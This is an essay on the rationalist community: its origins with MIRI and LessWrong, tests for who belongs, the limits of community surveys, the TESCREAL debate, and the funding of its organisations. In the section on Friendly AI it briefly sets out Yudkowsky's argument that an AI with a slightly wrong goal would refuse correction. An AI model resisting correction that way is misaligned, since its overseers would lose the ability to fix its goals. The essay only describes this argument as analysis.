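# The Rationalist Community's Research: Its Problems, Its Institutions and How to Survey Them

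## What the rationalist community is and how it began

The rationalist community is a movement of people who try to hold more accurate beliefs and act on them more effectively. It formed in the late 2000s around a few blogs, mainly LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), and many of its most active members live in the San Francisco Bay Area. It is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. Members write about probability, psychology, economics and philosophy, and many worry about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. They regard it as an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Even people whom outsiders would readily call rationalists disagree about who counts as a member.

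The rationalist community's concern with AI came before its focus on clear thinking, though newcomers often assume the opposite. Its oldest institution is an AI institute founded nine years before LessWrong, and the institute's founder began teaching reasoning when his work on AI stalled.

### An institute to build AI

In July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Futurists used "singularity" to mean the point at which smarter-than-human machines would change the world in ways no one could predict. Yudkowsky had been writing about it since 1996, on and around the mailing lists of transhumanists, who hope to extend human life and abilities through technology. On the blog Noahpinion, the writer Noah Smith traces the rationalists back to the Extropians, a transhumanist circle of the 1990s.

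The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its original aim was to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky examined this assumption and concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem that a machine smarter than people might not be more moral. The change was less sudden than this account suggests, because the founders' first tax filing had already given their purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They later launched a programming language called Flare to help build one, and cancelled it in 2003.

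Yudkowsky called the problem "Friendly AI". It is now usually called AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. His argument that it is difficult runs roughly as follows. Human brains are unlikely to be the best minds that physics allows, since neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second and evolution had no reason to hit on an optimal design. A mind's capability does not determine what it wants, and possible minds vary far more than human ones. A capable mind will also tend to protect whatever goals it has. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have the same reason to refuse a correction. If all of this holds, the goal has to be right before the AI becomes powerful. Each step has its critics, and one of the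 earliest was Yudkowsky's co-blogger.

### Why the institute turned to human error

Very few people wanted to work on this in the early 2000s. Yudkowsky responded by trying to produce more people who did, as his own statements over several years show.

The earliest dates from April 2003, when Yudkowsky wrote in an update to SL4, a mailing list on transhumanism and superintelligence, that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. He had therefore linked the two projects more than three years before the first blog post. In 2005 he wrote chapters for an academic volume on global catastrophes, including one on the cognitive biases that distort people's judgement of such risks. Later, in the essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he recalled that after years of bogging down he had "explicitly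 recursed on the job of creating rationalists", using a programming term to mean that he turned first to a task on which the original one depended.

In 2011 he said that an appeal to save the world through AI research would lose out to a charity for sick kittens unless the audience already knew about scope insensitivity (people's concern hardly grows with the number of victims), the affect heuristic (people judge a risk by how it makes them feel) and marginal expected utility (the good that one more dollar or hour can be expected to do). Donors and researchers had to learn to distrust their first reaction before they would consider the argument about AI. He added that the institute had grown faster since he started explaining the basics.

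LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives a less flattering account. Yudkowsky was often annoyed and disappointed by the people he argued with on SL4. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and withdrew to do AI safety research by himself. When that went too slowly, he returned to teaching. MIRI's own record is consistent with the main point, since it lists the blog posts under his "field-building efforts".

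AI was only part of the motive, though. In the essay on common interest, Yudkowsky also named atheism and the legalisation of marijuana as causes that would gain from a more rational public. According to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, LessWrong barred discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI when it opened, so the site is unlikely to have existed purely to recruit for the institute.

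### Overcoming Bias and the Sequences

The economist Robin Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. An early snapshot of the site lists 21 contributors, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. In November and December 2008 the two debated at length whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected slower progress, spread over many competing projects.

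Yudkowsky posted nearly every day for about two years, finishing in April 2009. Readers call these posts the Sequences, because he grouped them into series to be read in order. An edited version came out in 2015 as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, with 333 essays in six books. GreaterWrong's *Rationality*, a reference page on the ebook, describes it as an introduction to the formative ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI and several neighbouring groups. Yudkowsky opens the ebook's preface by remarking how many things he now thinks he did completely wrong.

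Two definitions from the Sequences underlie the community's later work. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Yudkowsky distinguished epistemic rationality, which is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which is systematically achieving one's values. He called the second "winning" for short, and added that it need not come at anyone else's expense, since a person's values can include other people. He also rejected the picture of the rational person as an emotionless Mr Spock. Hunches and feelings are part of what a mind uses to track the world, and they can do this well or badly.

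Each kind of rationality has a mathematical standard. The standard for beliefs is probability theory. People often break one of its laws, that A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. For example, experimental subjects who read a sketch of a man named Bill rated "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more likely than "Bill plays jazz". The standard for actions is decision theory, under which a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Rationalists call beliefs and choices that meet these standards "Bayesian", after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes.

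Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose a shop loses one parcel in ten, and a customer's parcel has shown no tracking update for a week. Lost parcels go silent like this 90% of the time. Parcels that will still arrive do so 20% of the time. Out of 100 parcels the shop loses 10, of which 9 go silent; the other 90 will arrive, and 18 of those go silent as well. That makes 27 silent parcels, 9 of them lost:

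P(lost | silent) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

So the customer should move from 10% (the prior) to about 33% (the posterior). Many people given a problem like this answer close to 90%, because they look at how well the evidence fits the bad outcome and forget how rare it was to begin with. If another, independent sign turns up, the 33% becomes the new prior and the customer repeats the calculation.

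Hardly anyone does these calculations in daily life, and Yudkowsky conceded that for most real problems the full calculation is too large even for a computer. He said this was why there was a whole website instead of one page of axioms, because people need habits that bring them nearer to the right answer without the arithmetic, and they need to know where their own minds tend to go wrong. He also conceded that the mathematics has unsettled questions, such as how to choose when someone else has already predicted the decision. Those questions later became a research field of their own.

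### LessWrong and its offshoots

LessWrong launched as a test version on 26 February 2009 and opened to posts from its users on 5 March, so some histories date it to February and others to March. The site started with Yudkowsky's old posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The new site let readers vote on posts and comments. At its peak, between 2011 and 2013, it had more than 15,000 page views a day.

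A good part of that audience came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length piece of fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in February 2010. In it, Harry applies the scientific method to magic. A quarter of the 1,636 readers LessWrong surveyed in 2013 had found the site through the story, and several of MIRI's larger donors first heard of the institute the same way.

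The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which develops reasoning techniques and teaches them at workshops, came out of an attempt to teach the material in person. After a trial "minicamp" in the summer of 2011, organisers filed the papers for a nonprofit that July. They ran it as the "Rationality Group" until they announced its present name in May 2012. On 13 February 2013 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, by then one of LessWrong's most popular writers, published the first post on his own blog, Slate Star Codex.

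### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then try to do it, mostly through donations and career choices. It took shape in the 2000s under the influence of philosophers such as Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and got its name in 2011. Its causes include global poverty, the welfare of farmed animals and existential risk.

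The two movements met largely on LessWrong. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% of respondents had first heard of the movement there, but by 2020 the share had fallen to 8.2%. Some of the early contact was unfriendly. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, published a long explanation on LessWrong of why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. Four years later Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 while stating "strong reservations" about its technical research, and gave CFAR more than $1 million. Smith considers effective altruism a largely separate movement that joined the discussion of AI safety after the basic ideas were in place. LessWrong's 2016 survey mostly fits that view. The overlap was large, with 664 of 3,060 respondents (about 22%) calling themselves effective altruists, but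 most respondents were outside the movement.

### Dispersal and revival

LessWrong had declined by the time of that survey. Its leading writers had begun to leave around 2013, and accounts differ somewhat on why. According to the entry on LessWrong at the EA Forum, the effective altruists' own discussion site, Yudkowsky switched his main effort to fan fiction. According to LessWrong's own history, MIRI by then had enough support for him to return to AI research. Both may be true, since he was still publishing the novel in 2015. The other reasons are less disputed. More rationalists had moved to the Bay Area and could talk in person, CFAR did most of its work offline, and writers with a following preferred blogs where they didn't have to ask whether a topic belonged. Some people also felt that the main things about rationality had been said. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its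 earlier level, and some people declared the site dead.

The community went on without it. LessWrong's *Rationalist movement*, a page from late 2017, describes Alexander as arguably the most influential figure left, and Slate Star Codex as the scattered readers' largest gathering place.

LessWrong's revival began in 2016, when a long-standing user known as Vaniver took over the site with full authority to make decisions. Vaniver backed Oliver Habryka, who put together the site's first full-time team. The team rebuilt the software from scratch and opened the new version to the public on 20 September 2017. The Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research on AI alignment that shares software and posts with LessWrong, followed in 2018. In *A brief history of LessWrong*, Ruben Bloom (2019) reported that activity had recovered and held steady. Bloom worked on the site and had reason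 to view it favourably, but Nuño Sempere, who evaluated several organisations of this kind in 2021, also concluded that LessWrong had recovered.

Habryka had revived LessWrong because he thought its failure was holding back a community that could affect the long-term future. Four years later, he no longer thought a good website was enough. In October 2021 his team became Lightcone Infrastructure and took on broader work, including providing space in Berkeley for people to work and meet. LessWrong is now one of its projects.

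The community that grew out of this has no membership list or head office, and much of its research first appears as forum posts. An outsider therefore has to work out what the people in it study, how successful they have been, and what is missing.

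## Deciding which people and organisations to count

Nobody keeps a list of rationalists, so any count depends on how the counter decides who belongs. Scott Alexander once reported that only 13% of surveyed Slate Star Codex commenters identified as rationalists. Counting all of those commenters would give a total more than seven times as large as counting only those who identified as rationalists. Alexander warned against confusing his comment section with the community. Almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented on the blog, so a count of commenters would miss most of them, as well as include many people who don't use the label.

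People who argue about membership mostly rely on one of four tests: what people call themselves, where they take part, who funds and staffs an organisation, and where its ideas came from.

### What each test catches and misses

Asking people what they call themselves is easy and gives them a say in whether they are counted. It works less well when people have reasons to avoid the label. One LessWrong user wrote that many people at technology start-ups had read the Sequences, kept what was useful and moved on, partly because they didn't want a search for their real name to lead to LessWrong comments. Many others give an ambiguous answer. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 264 people said whether they considered themselves members of the LessWrong community: 120 answered yes, 112 "sorta" and 32 no. The sample therefore contains 120 members, or 232 if "sorta" counts as yes. Self-description is an even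 weaker test for organisations, because it relies on what their leaders say.

Participation is easier to check, because forum accounts, comments and workshop attendance leave records. In 2016 Alexander proposed a social version of this test, which a page on the Alignment Forum reproduces. He wrote that the community consists of people who met through reading LessWrong and who tend to befriend, work with and date each other. That definition would also include much of Leverage Research, a Bay Area institute with its own theory of psychology, but exclude silent readers such as the writer Sheon Han, who describes in *Rat Traps* reading the Sequences and following rationalist blogs from 2015 on without ever going to a meetup or taking part in LessWrong. Who counts also depends heavily on how much participation is required. About 65% of the people who answered the 2024 survey's question on LessWrong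 meetups didn't attend them, and 91% had never been to a workshop of the kind CFAR runs.

Funding and staffing matter mainly for organisations. Grants and job histories are public more often than opinions are, and they can reveal ties that nobody advertises. But a funder need not agree with the people it pays. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI while stating strong reservations about its technical work. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anyone who relied on grants alone would have to call OpenAI an effective altruist organisation. Funding and staffing records also miss unpaid work, which is a serious gap because the community does so much of its thinking in forum posts.

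Tracing ideas to their source picks up influence that the other tests miss. Han thinks an attentive reader of the rationalist blogs could almost have watched the present state of AI take shape, including the group that went on to form the AI company Anthropic. But most ideas have several sources. Bayes' theorem is more than two centuries older than LessWrong, so a statistician's use of it is not evidence of rationalist influence. The test needs evidence that an idea passed from one group to the other, such as a citation, a former member on the staff or an explicit acknowledgement.

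A fifth possibility is to ask what people believe. Alexander considered this and gave up on it because plenty of people want to be rational without belonging to the community, many transhumanists aren't rationalists and vice versa, and almost everyone agrees that Bayesian statistics is useful for some things. The 2024 survey supports him. Only 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Only 13 of 262 had signed up for cryonics (freezing a body after death in the hope of reviving it later) or were finishing the paperwork, though outsiders often associate the practice with rationalists.

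### What the community surveys can establish

Most of the numbers that people quote about rationalists and effective altruists come from three regular surveys. The latest LessWrong results are from the 2024 survey, which 279 people took, down from 558 a year earlier and 3,083 in 2016. Its organiser, who writes as Screwtape, attributed some of the drop to publicising it less. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments*, Screwtape planned to publish the next results in late January 2026, but LessWrong's own list, *Surveys*, contains only the questionnaire. The Astral Codex Ten survey is much bigger, with 5,975 respondents according to *ACX Survey Results 2025*. The 2024 EA Survey, run by the think tank Rethink Priorities, had 2,078.

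Adding these figures together would count some people more than once. Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* found that 88 of 184 LessWrong respondents (47.8%) had also taken the 2022 Astral Codex Ten survey. The surveys also use different criteria for inclusion. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was even loosely involved in its community, so its sample mixes people who qualify by self-description with people who qualify by participation.

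All three depend on volunteers, and committed members are more likely to volunteer. Suppose a community has 1,000 committed members and 9,000 casual ones, and 20% of the committed members and 2% of the casual ones fill in a survey. With 200 committed respondents and 180 casual ones, committed members appear to make up 53% of the community, when the true figure is 10%. Doubling both response rates would double the sample without correcting the error, because the committed share would still be 53%.

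The real surveys show signs of this. In LessWrong's 2024 sample, 27% said that at least one of their posts had reached the site's front page. Screwtape refused to believe that this held for users in general and called it an obvious selection effect. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, a technical companion to the EA Survey, warns that non-response is high and probably varies between groups. The EA Survey's researchers also suspect that less engaged people are less likely to take part, but they can't correct for this because no one knows the makeup of the whole movement. The survey may miss many people, since the EA Forum's team recorded 13,700 logged-in users in the year to September 2023, more than six times the number who took the 2024 EA Survey.

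Random sampling would avoid the problem, but it is too expensive for groups this small. When the EA researchers surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States, they found around 150 who plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and between one and three who seemed to have any real engagement with it. At that rate, finding 300 engaged effective altruists would take about 600,000 to 1.8 million interviews.

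Commenters are also a poor substitute for readers. Judging by his comment section, Alexander expected Astral Codex Ten readers to want harsh punishment for crime, but 86% of respondents to the 2025 survey wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence. LessWrong's busiest threads may be a similarly poor guide to its readers.

Some differences between the surveys are still large enough to be informative. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 27.5% of respondents chose "libertarian" as the closest political label, and Han puts the figure at about 20% in that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. It was 7.3% in the EA Survey, where 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left. The surveys worded their questions differently, so the exact gap means little, but I expect fairer samples would put the surveys in the same order.

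It is less clear how well the Astral Codex Ten survey describes rationalists. Han calls the 2024 edition the closest thing to a census of the community. Screwtape's *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* sets out to compare rationalists with the general public and relies mainly on the blog's survey. If the 13% figure for commenters is even roughly right for readers too, most of the blog's readers in that comparison wouldn't call themselves rationalists.

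### The postrationalists and the Zizians

Two groups that left are especially hard to classify.

The postrationalists are a loose set of writers and readers, many of them former rationalists, who found the community dogmatic or thought it neglected the parts of a good life that are hard to measure. They also go by TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter". People drifted away without a formal split and wrote more about culture, ritual and meaning, on blogs such as David Chapman's Meaningness and the group blog Ribbonfarm, while rationalists kept writing about biases, evidence and decisions. Some people call themselves postrationalists as a hedge, because they have moved a little away from rationalist orthodoxy.

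Rationalists have disputed whether they and the postrationalists really disagree. One LessWrong user complained that descriptions of the divide always attack a caricature in which rationalists ignore emotion and intuition. Yudkowsky had rejected that picture in the Sequences, and CFAR taught people to use their feelings as information. By such definitions, the user argued, Yudkowsky would be a postrationalist too. The same user suspected that the real cause was disappointment. The community had promised that better thinking would make people win, most members hadn't become conspicuously successful, and the postrationalists distanced themselves from this failure by dropping the name. A more sympathetic participant thought that the two groups differed mainly in what they liked to write about. This explanation fits the 2024 LessWrong survey better, since 31 of 257 respondents said that they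 belonged, or "sorta" belonged, to post-rationality, which suggests that they hadn't left the community.

The Zizians broke bitterly with the community. They are a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota that formed on the edge of the Bay Area rationalist scene and strongly emphasises veganism and anarchism. They accused the community's organisations and leaders of discriminating against transgender people and of misusing donations to pay off someone who had alleged sexual misconduct. They also objected that plans for an AI friendly to humans gave no weight to animals. The group became widely known in 2025, when its members came under suspicion of involvement in four murders. Anna Salamon, CFAR's director, compared its beliefs to those of a doomsday cult.

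### Applying the tests

The table applies the four tests to these two groups and to three organisations. A tie to effective altruism alone doesn't count as a yes, because the table covers only ties to the rationalist community.

| | Uses the label | Takes part | Funding and staff | Source of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Yes, through its founder | Yes | Yes | Yes; many of the ideas began there |
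| GiveWell | No | Barely; a founder posted on LessWrong in 2012 | No; two finance workers started it | Mostly no; it is older than LessWrong |
| Anthropic | No | Some employees do | Early ties, mainly to effective altruism | Partly |
| Postrationalists | No, though some keep a foot in both camps | Often | No central organisation to test | Yes |
| Zizians | No, since the break | Formerly | No | Partly, with veganism and anarchism added |

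MIRI counts under any definition. GiveWell is the clearest example of an organisation that people include by association. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts how Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start it in 2007. GiveWell analyses how much good charities do, and it belongs to the history of effective altruism. Its main early contact with the rationalists was Karnofsky's explanation of why it wouldn't recommend their AI institute.

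Anthropic is harder to classify. Scribner reports that Time magazine found deep effective altruist ties among its early staff and funders. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a home with Karnofsky, who is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and prominent effective altruist later convicted of fraud, was an early investor. These ties are good evidence of a shared social circle, but much weaker evidence of the company's views or of how much the community's blog posts influenced its later decisions.

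### The TESCREAL thesis

Two critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, draw the widest boundary in use. They group the rationalists with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect smarter-than-human machines and want to bring them about safely. Cosmists hope that humanity will merge with its technology and spread through space. Longtermists hold that protecting future generations should be a top priority.

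Gebru and Torres argue that these movements form one bundle. They say that the same people are involved in several of them, that each took ideas from earlier ones, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which hoped to breed better humans. In their view, the bundle also explains why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do nearly any mental task, because people who expect a technological utopia and people who fear that the wrong machine will prevent one both have a reason to want to build it first.

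Considerable evidence supports the claim about descent. Yudkowsky, for example, came from the transhumanist mailing lists and named his institute after the singularity. The memberships also overlap. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 26% of respondents said they were effective altruists and another 31% said "sorta".

The replies mostly accept the family tree but dispute what follows from it. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory in 2023 and objected that it leaves out transhumanism's left-wing tradition. Another objection is that the members of the supposed bundle want incompatible things. Even a single organisation can reverse its aims, as MIRI did: it now wants to halt the development of superintelligence, the opposite of what its founders intended. Finally, a claim about AI risk can be true regardless of who first made it.

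I find the thesis more useful as intellectual history than as a list of members. It helps explain why people in several movements talk about the far future in similar terms. As a list, it groups someone who compares malaria charities with someone who hopes to upload human minds, and it gives no way to predict which of them wants AI research to stop.

### The 2026 memo on effective altruism

Membership became a political question in September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. The US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Later that month, a memo on the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported for the news site Axios that its author was a political adviser to President Trump who didn't work at the White House.

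The memo presents effective altruism as a fringe, cult-like movement that "built the AI-doom pipeline". It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network and calls their connections "The Anthropic knot". It also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, though Curi and Caputo note that it doesn't directly tie these to Amodei. Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, has said effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

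Noah Smith objected on his blog that the memo identified the wrong group. He wrote that the people who worry obsessively about AI safety are the rationalists, and that effective altruists joined the discussion later. He also thinks effective altruism probably has much less influence on it than people suppose.

Smith is right about the origin of the ideas, since Yudkowsky's institute was working on the problem years before effective altruism had a name. The memo has more of a case on money. Groups linked to effective altruism, notably Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), have paid for AI safety research for years, and a movement that arrived late can still matter a lot if it brings most of the funding. The memo's claim about Amodei is weaker than its claims about ideas and money. The Standard names the movement's early organisers as Karnofsky and Hassenfeld at GiveWell, and the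 philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who in 2009 started a pledge to give away at least 10% of one's income. Amodei knew some of these people well, but that doesn't make him a founder of the movement.

### Where to draw the line

The right boundary depends on what the count is for. A sociologist studying how rationalists live, or what they are like, should use a narrow definition: people who call themselves rationalists and also take part. This excludes casual blog readers and people who like the label but have never met another member. Former members need a separate category. A study of whether the community harms people would be misleadingly favourable if it left out everyone who had quit in anger, so it should include the Zizians and the postrationalists, even though neither group meets the narrow definition.

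A survey of research needs a much wider boundary, because useful work on a problem often comes from people who would never call themselves rationalists. I would include a piece of work if its author takes part in the community's forums, if a rationalist organisation paid for it, or if it continues a line of research that rationalists started and there is evidence of the connection. These criteria cover all of MIRI's research and some of Anthropic's papers on alignment, though including those papers doesn't make Anthropic a rationalist company. I would include GiveWell's methods for comparing charities as the work of a neighbouring organisation, where they are relevant to research into which problems matter most. I would also include postrationalist essays that contain ideas about how to reason.

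The wide boundary makes the community look more productive than it is. A good paper from a large AI company could be credited to a few bloggers just because it addressed a question they had raised. A survey can correct for this by recording which of the three conditions each piece of work met. Anyone who wants to know what the community achieved by itself can then remove the work that qualified only because it continued a rationalist line of research.

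## Listing the institutions and reading their budgets

Nobody publishes a complete list of the organisations that do or fund the community's research. An outsider has to build one from funders' grant records, tax filings, annual reviews and fundraising posts.

### Where the names and figures come from

Grant records are the quickest place to start, because a few funders support many of the groups and every recipient is a candidate for the list. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) both post their grants online. SFF recommends grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

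Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* records $4.5 million over two years, or about $2.25 million a year, for the organisation that runs LessWrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) pays some applicants early through "speculation grants", which count towards whatever the fund later recommends, so adding the two kinds of grant together counts some dollars twice. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a separate figure for cases where the early payment was larger than the recommendation.

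Tax filings show actual spending. Most American charities file a Form 990 each year, and the news organisation ProPublica puts the forms online for free. The forms often appear more than a year after the spending, and each covers a legal entity, which may house several projects. CFAR, for example, used to be the umbrella organisation for Lightcone, so its older totals are a poor guide to what its workshops cost. MIRI's accounts likewise include money that donors set aside for AI Impacts, a research group with its own leader.

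Annual reviews and fundraising posts are more current and usually the best guide to what an organisation does now. But the organisations publishing them want donations, and the sum they ask for is rarely the budget. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) asked for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget, so the full budget must have been larger. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to pay for extra staff in 2026 and then keep everyone employed until June 2027.

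Old records also list organisations that no longer exist. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, for example, closed in April 2024. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it did much of the early academic work on existential risk.

The table covers nine of the main institutions. A dash marks a figure best taken from the latest tax filing, because an old number or a guess would be worse than a blank.

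| Body | Present purpose | Size | Latest spending or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Warns about superintelligence and works out how governments could halt its development | About 7 full-time staff in communications, plus governance and operations | $7.66M spent in 2025 |
| CFAR | Develops and teaches reasoning techniques | – | – |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, a conference campus and a grants platform | Campus of about 30,000 square feet | About $6.3M in 2025, roughly half of it from customers |
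| Alignment Research Center | Theoretical work on alignment, as a backup if today's methods fail | – | – |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Supports the effective altruism movement with conferences, groups and a forum | – | No total; Lightcone's rough guess for its conferences in earlier years is $6M a year |
| Rethink Priorities | Studies which problems and remedies deserve resources; runs the EA Survey | – | – |
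| Forethought | Studies how to manage the transition to a world with superintelligent AI | 13 to 16 full-time posts planned for 2026 | $4.1M to $5.1M budgeted for 2026 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Studies conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems, to prevent suffering on a vast scale | – | Sought $400,000 towards its 2026 budget |
| Balsa Research | Campaigns to reform the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between US ports for American ships | 2 staff | $280,000 raised in 2025; about $250,000 would keep it running much as now |

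The entry for the Alignment Research Center is based on *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Paul Christiano, who leads the centre, helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT. The figures for Balsa come from its fundraising letter (Zvi, 2026), which its founder, Zvi Mowshowitz, published on his blog. He writes mostly about AI.

Adding these budgets together would not give the size of the field, because they cover different years, some are plans, and one organisation's grant to another would appear in both totals.

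### MIRI's accounts

MIRI publishes enough to show how much a total budget can differ from a research budget. In December 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with about $7.1 million spent and $10 million in reserve. Its median projection for 2026 spending was $8 million, though fast growth could take that above $10 million. MIRI likes to hold two years of expenses in reserve, or $16 million at the median projection, so it set out to raise the missing $6 million.

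Donors gave just over $1.8 million, and a grant from the SFF matched the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar. The $6 million target included the grant, so the total was $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. About 350 people gave, and most of the money arrived in the last week of December.

MIRI split its 2026 projection into $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The rounded figures add up to $8.1 million, of which research is about 28%. Most of this isn't alignment work, because MIRI counts the bulk of its governance work as research, including a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. It says it supports only "a small amount" of technical alignment work in-house, having come to think that alignment research would not succeed in time. Entering MIRI's whole budget under alignment research would overstate the true figure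 by a factor of at least 3.5, and probably by much more.

The projection was made before the year's books closed. MIRI's *Financial Statements*, which the auditors signed in July 2026, give actual spending for 2025 and the year before:

| | 2024, audited | 2025, audited | 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25M (50%) | $1.76M (23%) | $2.3M (28%) |
| Outreach | $1.76M (27%) | $3.80M (50%) | $3.2M (40%) |
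| Management, operations and fundraising | $1.47M (23%) | $2.09M (27%) | $2.6M (32%) |
| Total | $6.48M | $7.66M | $8.1M |

MIRI's research spending fell by 46% in 2025, while its outreach spending more than doubled. Part of the change was temporary, since MIRI launched the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year and its advertising bill rose from $250 to $350,309. But the 2026 projection doesn't return research to its old share of the budget, so the book can't be the whole explanation.

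Two things in the same accounts could mislead a quick reader. The notes still describe MIRI's work as the "study of the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", which was a fair description ten years ago. The accounts also show both a loss and a surplus for 2025. MIRI took in $4.6 million that year and spent $7.7 million, and the total column shows the loss of about $3.1 million. The column for money without donor restrictions shows a surplus of almost $3 million, because $6.4 million from earlier gifts became free to spend that year and was moved into that column.

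Outsiders can't trace MIRI's spending to individual projects. When a commenter on the EA Forum asked for more detail, a MIRI employee confirmed that the institute doesn't publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget. MIRI had kept research private by default for years, for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, but the employee said this wasn't why the lists were missing.

MIRI's reserves roughly tripled after its 2025 fundraiser. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as the 350 donors to the December fundraiser combined.

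### How the main funders choose

Moskovitz and Tallinn are the two most important donors for this list. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names them as the funders of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. They donate in quite different ways.

Tallinn has mostly relied on other people's judgement. In what it calls the S-Process, the SFF recruits a panel of recommenders for each round, who read the applications and estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation. A good project might need its first $100,000 to survive but spend its fifth on nicer offices. Software turns these estimates into proposed grants, the recommenders discuss and revise them, and the funders decide how much weight to give each recommender.

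One enthusiastic recommender can be enough for an applicant to get a grant, without winning over a committee. This has led to some unusual grants, including ones for giving rivers legal rights and for longevity research, though most of Tallinn's money goes to work on superintelligent AI.

The panels have little time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) wrote that he put in well over the required hours in two rounds and still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He also gave low priority to training new people, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour it. An SFF grant is therefore decent evidence that some informed person liked a project, but only weak evidence that anyone examined it closely.

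Coefficient Giving employs specialists who each work on one area, and it has directed over a billion dollars of Moskovitz's money. Its teams for global health and wellbeing use an explicit threshold: a grant has to produce at least 1,000 units of value for every dollar spent, where one unit is roughly the benefit of an extra dollar to someone on a middling American income. A passage by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, which Zvi quotes, applies this to the Jones Act. At that threshold the teams would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the law ten years early. Working backwards:

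value of early repeal = (1,000 × $1.7 million) / 0.01 = 170 billion units

The calculation assumes that the law does about 17 billion units of damage a year. If the real damage were half that, the same 1% chance would be worth only $850,000. The method is useful because a critic can see which number to dispute. It still involves guesswork, because nobody knows whether a campaign raises the chance of repeal by 1% or by 0.01%.

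Work on catastrophic risks is harder to value, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, said his team puts a lot of effort into judging which past projects brought people and knowledge into AI safety. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had had a strongly positive effect, but they still weren't assured of funding.

### Lightcone loses its funders and builds a platform for them

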